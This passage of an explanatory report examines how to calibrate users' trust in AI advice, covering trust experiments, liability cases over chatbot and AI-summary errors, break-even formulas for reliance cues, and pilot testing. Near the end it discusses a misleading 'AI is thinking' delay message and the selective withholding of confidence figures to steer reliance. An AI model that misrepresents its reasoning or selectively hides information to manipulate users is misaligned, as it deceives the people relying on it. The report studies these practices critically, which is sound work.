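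Collins and Juvina looked for the same behaviour in a new investment game. Each participant received 40 points per round and could send any number of them to three partners, who were really computer programs. The game multiplied whatever a partner received by four. For the first 70 rounds, the partners returned three-quarters of the multiplied amount, so sending 10 points brought back 30. For the last 50 rounds, they returned about as much as the participant had sent. One partner was available every round, another about every third round and another about every sixth.

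People sent less to the two partners who were often unavailable than to the one who was always available, although all three were equally generous. Collins and Juvina call this under-trust. After the partners became less generous, people sharply reduced what they sent to the one who was always available and briefly sent more to the other two. Collins and Juvina interpret this brief increase as a deliberate attempt to build new relationships by over-trusting.

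The experiment gives only weak support for that interpretation. Of the 44 people recruited, 11 were excluded because their behaviour looked erratic. The increase in trust was too small and brief for the main statistical analysis to detect, and it brought no benefit because the programs never responded to it. It may not have been over-trust, since it happened within about three rounds, when many participants would have had little or no evidence that the less available partners had become less generous. Moving points to those partners could have been a sensible guess.

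Another problem with applying the argument to AI advice is that an ordinary diagnostic tool doesn't become more accurate when a doctor trusts it. The parallel is closer if the system learns from its users' corrections, or if users get better results as they learn to work with it. Temporary over-trust could also help someone out of the avoidance trap by giving them a chance to see a good system succeed.

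This could justify encouraging a reluctant user to try a system on tasks where mistakes do little harm and are easy to notice. It is a much weaker reason to let someone keep over-trusting a tool that gives medical or legal advice, especially if they may never learn which answers were wrong.

### Why an organisation may prefer one direction

A company that earns money from subscriptions or advertising usually benefits when people use its assistant more, whether or not they check the answers, so its interests don't always match its users' need for calibrated trust. This could influence a product even if nobody intends to mislead users. A team that chose between designs by satisfaction ratings would have preferred the language-model search tool and the assistant that asked questions first, and could easily have missed the extra mistakes. This is an inference from incentives, as none of these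 experiments studied how companies choose designs.

Marai and colleagues write that research on visual explanations of AI has traditionally aimed to increase trust, partly because researchers assumed people would be reluctant to adopt the technology. They now argue for reducing over-reliance without pushing people to reject AI altogether.

Fear of lawsuits, by contrast, gives companies a reason to show warnings. A warning is easy to display, and the company can point to it later if an answer causes harm. Two cases suggest that this protection has limits.

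In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that its chatbot was a separate entity. Blanchard and colleagues note that the Canadian tribunal rejected this argument and held the airline responsible. The case doesn't directly show what would have happened if the chatbot had displayed a prominent warning.

The second case concerns Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear with its search results. Two Munich publishing companies complained that these summaries linked them to fraud and subscription traps by confusing them with other businesses. On 28 May 2026, the Munich regional court ordered Google to stop making most of the disputed claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach (LG München I, 2026). The court treated the summaries as Google's own content, so Google couldn't use the legal protections for hosts and ordinary search results.

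Google argued that users could check the linked sources and already knew not to trust AI blindly. A German court rejected that defence and found that readers had no indication that the content was unreliable (Connor, 2026, *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*, DW). The summaries were labelled "AI overview", so the court apparently didn't think the label alone was enough of a warning.

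The ruling leaves open whether a clearer warning would have changed the outcome. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, describes it as an interim (temporary) injunction, and Google said it would appeal. The harm also fell on people other than the users. A reader who sees a warning may decide to check a claim, but the company named in the claim has no say in that and may still lose customers.

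Correcting the answer can help both. By the time of the judgment, Google's search was showing different summaries that included a warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious business.

The person who relied on the AI can also be held responsible. Blanchard and colleagues cite courts in several countries that punished lawyers for filing documents with invented citations. The courts treated the citations as the lawyers' failure to check the work, not as excusable errors by a tool. A warning may therefore matter legally because it tells users that checking is their job, even if it doesn't help them check.

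A small, permanent notice that the assistant can make mistakes may do little for users, as Kıyak and colleagues' trial with medical students suggested. It is still an obvious compromise for a company that wants both frequent use and legal cover, because it doesn't interrupt anyone and the company's lawyers can cite it.

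## Setting the size of the correction and testing it

A cue that lowers reliance usually prevents some mistakes and causes others. Whether it is worth using depends on how often the system is right when it disagrees with the user, and on how serious each kind of mistake is.

### The break-even point

Let $p$ be the share of disagreements in which the system's advice is good. Let $G$ be reliance on good advice and $S$ self-reliance against bad advice, the two rates that Bo and colleagues measured for a disclaimer, highlighting and a withheld answer. If a right decision means accepting good advice or rejecting bad advice, then

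$$\text{rate of right decisions} = pG + (1-p)S$$

Their rates on the logic questions would give these numbers of right decisions in every 100 disagreements:

| | $G$ | $S$ | $p = 0.5$ | $p = 0.7$ | $p = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cue | 0.66 | 0.44 | 55.0 | 59.4 | 63.8 |
| Disclaimer | 0.71 | 0.56 | 63.5 | 66.5 | 69.5 |
| Highlighting | 0.52 | 0.62 | 57.0 | 55.0 | 53.0 |
| Withheld answer | 0.58 | 0.63 | 60.5 | 59.5 | 58.5 |

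A cue that raises $S$ but lowers $G$ breaks even when

$$p = \frac{\text{gain in } S}{\text{gain in } S + \text{loss in } G}$$

Highlighting breaks even at $p$ = 0.18/(0.18 + 0.14), or about 0.56. If the advice is good in more than 56% of disagreements, people make better decisions without the highlighting. Withholding the answer breaks even at about 0.70. The disclaimer improved both rates, so on these figures it helps at any value of $p$.

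The calculation so far treats rejecting good advice and following bad advice as equally harmful. At $p = 0.9$, highlighting leads people to reject 12.6 more pieces of good advice and accept 1.8 fewer pieces of bad advice in every 100 disagreements. It helps overall only if following bad advice is over seven times as harmful as rejecting good advice. For the withheld answer, the threshold is just under four times.

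Bo and colleagues didn't make this calculation, and the results are point estimates from small samples. If the true drop in acceptance of good advice from highlighting were 7 points instead of 14, its break-even point would be 0.72. If the drop were 21 points, it would be 0.46. Chance could easily produce a 7-point error, so a designer shouldn't treat 0.56 as a constant.

In the last column of the table, where $p = 0.9$, someone who accepted every piece of advice would make 90 right decisions in 100, far more than people made with any of these cues or with none. A designer whose system gives advice this accurate should probably look for a way to raise reliance.

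### Finding $p$

We can't take $p$ for a real product from the experiment, because Bo and colleagues deliberately showed good and bad advice equally often. We can't use the system's overall accuracy either. In the earlier example, where the system is right 80% of the time and the user 70%, the system was right in only 63% of their disagreements. At that value of $p$, highlighting would slightly worsen decisions and withholding the answer would slightly improve them.

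To estimate $p$, a designer needs to know what people would have answered without the system. Asking them first is simple, but Bo and colleagues note that answering before seeing advice can itself make people think harder. The designer can instead record the system's recommendations without showing them, then score the cases where they differed from the person's decision. With 100 scored disagreements, an estimate of 0.63 has a margin of error of about 9 points, which is too wide to tell whether $p$ is above or below 0.56 or 0.70. With 400, the margin is about 5 points.

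In many products, people see the recommendation without first giving their own answer. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues analysed this arrangement for yes-or-no decisions in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (2023). The same formula works if $p$ is the system's overall accuracy and the two rates cover all its recommendations, including those the user would have agreed with anyway.

Schoeffer and colleagues also warn against judging a change by accuracy alone, since two changes can produce the same accuracy through opposite effects on reliance. Similarly, in the table at $p = 0.7$, people make about 59 right decisions in 100 with or without the withheld answer, but they accept 63 pieces of advice without this cue and 52 with it. A designer who looked only at accuracy would think the cue had no effect, and might not expect it to do harm after the system improved.

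### When a right decision still gives a wrong answer

On a yes-or-no question, a user who rejects wrong advice ends up with the right answer. But on Bo and colleagues' five-option logic questions, many people who rejected a wrong answer kept their own, also wrong, answer. If the designer cares only about final answers, these rejections shouldn't count as a benefit.

Overall, 36% of first answers were right. Suppose the same share were right when the advice was bad, and that people with right and wrong first answers were equally likely to reject the bad advice. The benefit of extra rejections would then shrink to about a third of its size, and the break-even point would fall from 0.56 to about 0.32 for highlighting and from 0.70 to about 0.46 for the withheld answer.

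Those lower thresholds aren't always appropriate. A student who rejects bad advice and keeps working on the problem may learn more than one who adopts another wrong answer, and a doctor who rejects a wrong diagnosis may order another test. The designer has to determine what a rejection leads to before assigning it a value.

A cue also adds work when users already agree with the system. In the example with 63% good advice, withholding the answer leads to about two more right decisions per 100 disagreements. Users disagree with that system on only 38 of every 100 questions, so the gain is less than one right decision per 100 questions, but they have to work out the system's answer on all 100.

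### Trust cut-offs

A designer can limit a cue by showing it only to people whose trust is unusually high or low. After their preliminary study, Srinivasan and Thomason set their cut-offs at trust ratings below 5 and above 8 out of 10. In that study, people rejected the most correct advice at ratings below 5 and accepted the most wrong advice at 9 and 10.

Another product would need its own cut-offs. Srinivasan and Thomason point out that high trust may be less of a problem when the AI is much more accurate than the user. They suggest that later systems could also factor in the user's and the AI's confidence in the current answer.

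With enough data, a designer could use the break-even formula to calculate $pG + (1-p)S$ at each trust level, with and without the cue, and show the cue only at levels where it improves the result. Someone whose rating moves between 8 and 9 would still see the cue come and go, so it may be better to require two high ratings in a row before showing it.

If a program has to guess people's trust, its mistakes will reduce the benefit of a well-chosen cut-off.

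### Predicting what a cue will do

A person with high trust may be about to make the right choice anyway, and a person with moderate trust may be about to make a bad one. Fukuchi and Yamada addressed this in their 2023 CAPTCHA experiment by predicting the next choice directly. Their method, Pred-RC (short for Predictive Reliance Calibrator), works in four steps:

1. Estimate the AI's chance of success on the current image, $a$. The program calculated this from the AI's confidence figure.
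2. Predict the chance that the person will delegate the image if they see the confidence figure ($r_1$), and if they don't ($r_0$).
3. Measure how far each prediction is from $a$.
4. Show the figure only if it would reduce this distance by more than a threshold, $t$:

$$|r_0 - a| - |r_1 - a| > t$$

The paper prints the inequality in step 4 the other way round, which conflicts with its explanation that a higher threshold means fewer cues.

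The predictions came from a neural network that Fukuchi and Yamada trained on 151 people's choices. Its input included the images each person had seen, the cues they had received, what they had delegated and whether their own answers had matched the AI's. At best, it predicted choices correctly 81.6% of the time.

On one image, the program made these estimates:

| | With the figure | Without it |
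|---|---|---|
| Predicted chance of delegating | 65.7% | 34.9% |
| Distance from the AI's 85.4% chance of success | 19.7 points | 50.5 points |

Showing the figure would reduce the distance by about 31 points, so the program showed it and the person correctly chose the AI.

At the start of the same session, the person delegated the first three images and the AI failed on all of them, but the program gave no cue. Fukuchi and Yamada had set the threshold high so that it would show figures for only about 20% of images. On the fifth image, the program predicted a 96% chance of delegation, but the person, having seen the three failures, typed the characters by hand even though the AI would have been right.

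A quota therefore isn't a good way to limit the number of cues. Someone about to make several serious mistakes in a row needs several cues, while someone else may need none. Fukuchi and Yamada suggest that future versions could learn a threshold for giving cues that balances better performance against the burden of interruptions.

Pred-RC also does not account for the user's own skill. It is designed to match the user's chance of delegating to the AI's chance of success. But people who typed the characters themselves were right 84.4% of the time, so the AI was worth using on an image only if its chance of success was higher than that. If an AI is right 70% of the time and the user 50%, the user should delegate every time, and a cue that reduced delegation to 70% would make her less accurate. This probably mattered little in the experiment, because the AI's estimated chance of success was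 usually close to 0% or 100%.

Some participants may have needed few cues because they could learn the AI's weaknesses on their own. Of the 45 who left comments, 21 mentioned using visual features, such as a blue background, to decide. Selective cues could work less well when an AI's failures have no visible pattern.

### When accuracy isn't the only goal

The tests for over-trust and under-trust described earlier compare success rates. In his 2020 dissertation, Okamura proposed comparing expected utility instead, meaning the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability and added up:

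$$EU = \sum_i U(r_i)\,p_i$$

Here $r_i$ is an outcome, $U(r_i)$ its value and $p_i$ its probability. A user who delegates would then be over-trusting only if doing the task by hand had the higher expected utility. If every success is worth 1 and every failure 0, expected utility equals accuracy, so this test is the same as the original one.

In this invented example, an automatic pothole inspection is right 90% of the time and a person is right 81% of the time. Each correct inspection earns 1 point. A wrong automatic result loses 1 point because nobody looks at the picture again, while a person who is wrong usually notices and corrects the mistake without losing any points.

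$$EU_{\text{automatic}} = 0.90(1) + 0.10(-1) = 0.80$$

$$EU_{\text{by hand}} = 0.81(1) + 0.19(0) = 0.81$$

The accuracy test would call manual inspection under-trust and show a cue. The utility test wouldn't, because inspecting by hand is slightly better overall.

Okamura gives three examples from driving. Someone who enjoys driving may reasonably choose manual control even if the automation is more reliable. Autonomous driving has no utility in a zone where it is forbidden. A driver who wants to work during the journey has a third option, which is to let the car drive while she works. This option has four possible outcomes, because the driving and the work can each succeed or fail.

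Okamura had not tested the extension, and the hard part is finding the values. A designer who guesses them could label a sensible preference as a mistake, or give the company's interests more weight than the user's. The approach also works poorly for safety rules. If autonomous driving is forbidden on a road, the car should hand control to the driver, whatever the driver prefers.

Srinivasan and Thomason also suggested in 2026 using a utility function to weigh over-reliance against under-reliance. They suggest that this function could serve as the reward for training a program to decide when to step in.

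### Adjusting information as trust changes

Control engineers treat the user and the system as a loop in which software estimates the user's state, changes the display and monitors the result. Akash, McMahon and colleagues (2020) built such a loop in *Human Trust-based Feedback Control* to decide how much information a robot should give.

People searched simulated buildings that might contain gunmen, wearing either light or heavy armour. Light armour took 3 seconds, plus a 20-second penalty if gunmen were inside. Heavy armour always took 7 seconds. A robot that was right 70% of the time recommended which to wear. It gave its recommendation alone (low transparency), with a danger reading (medium), or with a danger reading and seven thermal images (high).

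The robot's advice shows why an accuracy figure alone can't settle how much people should rely on a system. When it recommended light armour, following the advice took 9 seconds on average:

$$0.7(3) + 0.3(23) = 9$$

Heavy armour took 7 seconds. The recommendation was usually right, but not often enough to be worth following without other evidence, such as the images. It would have needed to be right more than 80% of the time, because wrongly choosing light armour added 16 seconds, while choosing heavy armour unnecessarily added only 4. Participants didn't know how often the robot failed.

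Akash and colleagues used data from 196 people to model two hidden states, trust and workload, each either high or low. The software estimated trust from whether people followed the recommendation and workload from how long they took. It then chose the level of transparency that would maximise

$$R = \zeta R_T + (1-\zeta)R_W$$

where $R_T$ rewards good decisions, $R_W$ rewards fast responses and $\zeta$ sets the balance. With $\zeta = 0.50$, the software never showed the thermal images, because they slowed people down too much. With 0.91 or 0.95, it showed them when trust was very likely to be high, so that people could check a recommendation they might otherwise have accepted without thinking.

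In tests with 197 more people, always showing the images produced the best decisions. The adaptive versions fell between constant low and constant high transparency on both decision quality and speed. At $\zeta = 0.91$, people made better decisions than with constant medium transparency but took longer. Adapting transparency therefore let designers trade accuracy for speed, but these results don't clearly show that it works better than a suitable fixed level.

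"Trust" in this model is also very close to compliance. People in the high-trust state agreed with the robot 98% of the time, and those in the low-trust state disagreed more than 99% of the time. Srinivasan and Thomason's more recent attempts to infer people's reported trust from their sessions were much less successful, so a designer should be cautious about building a loop on such estimates. Srinivasan and Thomason also describe a 2025 method by Bhatt and colleagues that learns which form of support to show each user. It assumes a person will keep responding to the same support in the same way, which may not be true once their trust changes.

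### Running a pilot

Whichever of these methods is used, the cue still needs to be tested on the product's own users. A basic pilot would randomly assign some people to see the cue and others not to, include both right and wrong advice, and record how often each group accepts each kind, how much time people spend, and whether they keep using the system.

Randomising people is usually better than randomising individual answers. If the same person sees warnings on only some answers, what she learns from the warnings may affect her decisions on the rest and make her decisions on the two sets look more alike than they should.

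#### Right and wrong advice

If the system is usually right, an ordinary week of use may contain too little wrong advice to measure $S$. The designer can include extra wrong answers in a safe test environment, estimate $G$ and $S$ separately, and combine them using the real value of $p$. Planting errors in live medical or legal work would be hard to justify. People who see many mistakes may also become warier than ordinary users, so a longer pilot with a realistic error rate is better where possible.

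The pilot also has to be large enough to detect harm, because a small one may find "no significant loss" even when there is a loss. An 80% chance of detecting a drop in $G$ from 0.66 to 0.52 would require about 190 disagreements with good advice in each group, and detecting a drop to 0.61 would require about 1,450. Repeated decisions by the same person add less information than decisions by different people, so the numbers needed in practice would be higher.

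#### Repeated sessions

People may respond to a new warning and then stop noticing it, or they may need practice before it helps. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with such changes in behaviour.

They propose a design in which some people always have the assistance, some never do, some start at different times and some stop at different times. The same design works for a cue. Suppose a pilot produced these results in its sixth session (the numbers are invented):

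| Group | Right decisions per 100 disagreements |
|---|---|
| Never saw the cue | 58 |
| Saw it for the first time in session six | 64 |
| Saw it in every session | 59 |
| Saw it in sessions one to five, then lost it | 61 |

Wang and Baiocchi define four effects that these groups can reveal:

- **Immediate effect:** first-time users compared with people who never saw the cue (+6).
- **Habituation effect:** people who saw it every time compared with first-time users (−5).
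- **Global effect:** people who saw it every time compared with people who never did (+1).
- **Skilling effect:** people who lost the cue compared with people who never had it (+3).

A test lasting one session would have made this cue look very useful. By the sixth session, people had mostly stopped responding to it, but those who no longer saw it still did better than those who had never seen it. The designer might therefore show it only to new users.

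Dividing people into so many groups makes each comparison less precise. Wang and Baiocchi note that comparing people who always have the assistance with people who never do can estimate the global effect more efficiently. A small company could start with that comparison, as long as it runs it for several sessions.

#### Deciding when to stop

The designer should set the rules before seeing any results, since it is easy to find a reason to keep a cue that took months to build. For example:

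| Result | Response |
|---|---|
| The cue improves decisions, but acceptance of good advice falls by more than 5 points | Weaken it by showing it on fewer answers |
| Decisions are worse than without the cue, after weighting both errors by cost | Withdraw it |
| The benefit disappears after several sessions | Show it less often or only to new users |
| The cue drives away enough users to cancel its benefit | Replace it with something less disruptive |

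The 5-point limit is only an example, and a medical product might need a stricter one. The team should also decide how often it will check the data. If it checks five times, using the usual 5% significance level each time, the chance of a false alarm on any one measure rises to about 14%. Statistical methods for repeated checks can correct for this. An immediate safety problem should stop the pilot whatever the schedule.

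### When the model changes

A useful cue can become harmful when the model changes, even if users behave exactly as before. The next table applies Bo and colleagues' rates to systems of different accuracy. It assumes yes-or-no questions and a user who is right 70% of the time and whose mistakes are unrelated to the system's.

| System's accuracy | $p$ | Change with highlighting | Change with withheld answer |
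|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.50 | +2.0 | +5.5 |
| 80% | 0.63 | −2.2 | +1.9 |
| 90% | 0.79 | −7.4 | −2.4 |
| 95% | 0.89 | −10.5 | −5.0 |

The changes are the number of correct decisions gained or lost per 100 disagreements. A company that tested highlighting on the weakest system and kept it through three upgrades would end up making its users' decisions considerably worse.

Overall accuracy doesn't determine the new $p$, because the new model may get different questions wrong. It could improve mainly on questions that users already got right, which would reduce the number of disagreements without making its advice much more useful in the disagreements that used to matter. The designer can get a first estimate of $p$ by running the new model on old questions that already have recorded correct answers and people's unaided answers.

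$G$ and $S$ may change too, for example if the new model explains its wrong answers more persuasively. Checking this requires another test with people. Wang and Baiocchi's design assumes that the algorithm stays the same throughout the trial, so an update halfway through would mix the effect of the cue with the effect of the new model. Programs that predict reliance, such as Pred-RC, would also need new data because they were trained on people's responses to a particular AI.

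The value of $p$ also differs between users, since the same model will probably be right more often when it disagrees with a beginner than with an expert.

### Keeping the correction honest

A correction should be accurate, even though exaggerating how good or bad a system is could also change people's reliance on it. Warning that a system is "often wrong" when it is right 95% of the time might reduce over-reliance, but it would do so by misleading users. If a correction needs to be stronger, the designer can keep the facts the same and make the message more prominent or show it at a better moment.

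Srinivasan and Thomason's "AI is thinking" message was misleading in their experiment, since the simulated AI did no extra reasoning during the delay. They write that they don't condone using models of trust to manipulate people by misrepresenting an AI's beliefs.

True information can also mislead if a program shows only the parts that push people in the desired direction. Pred-RC's confidence figures were real, but the program withheld most of them when it ran with a high threshold. A product could avoid this by letting users see the figure for any answer on request, while still choosing when to draw attention to it.

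Users should also know that the system is modelling their trust, as Srinivasan and Thomason recommend. Okamura's design took the opposite approach. He reasoned that trust in the software that monitors users and issues cues wouldn't be an issue, because users wouldn't know it existed.

That simplifies an experiment, but in a product it would leave people unable to question a mistaken judgement about them. A doctor who keeps seeing arguments against the AI's diagnoses might conclude that the AI is unreliable, when they actually appear because the software has rated her trust as too high. A short explanation would let her interpret the cue correctly: "You've accepted most suggestions recently, so we're showing you reasons to double-check."

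Telling people about the monitoring might change how they respond. The pilot should therefore include the same disclosure as the finished product, or its results may not apply after launch.
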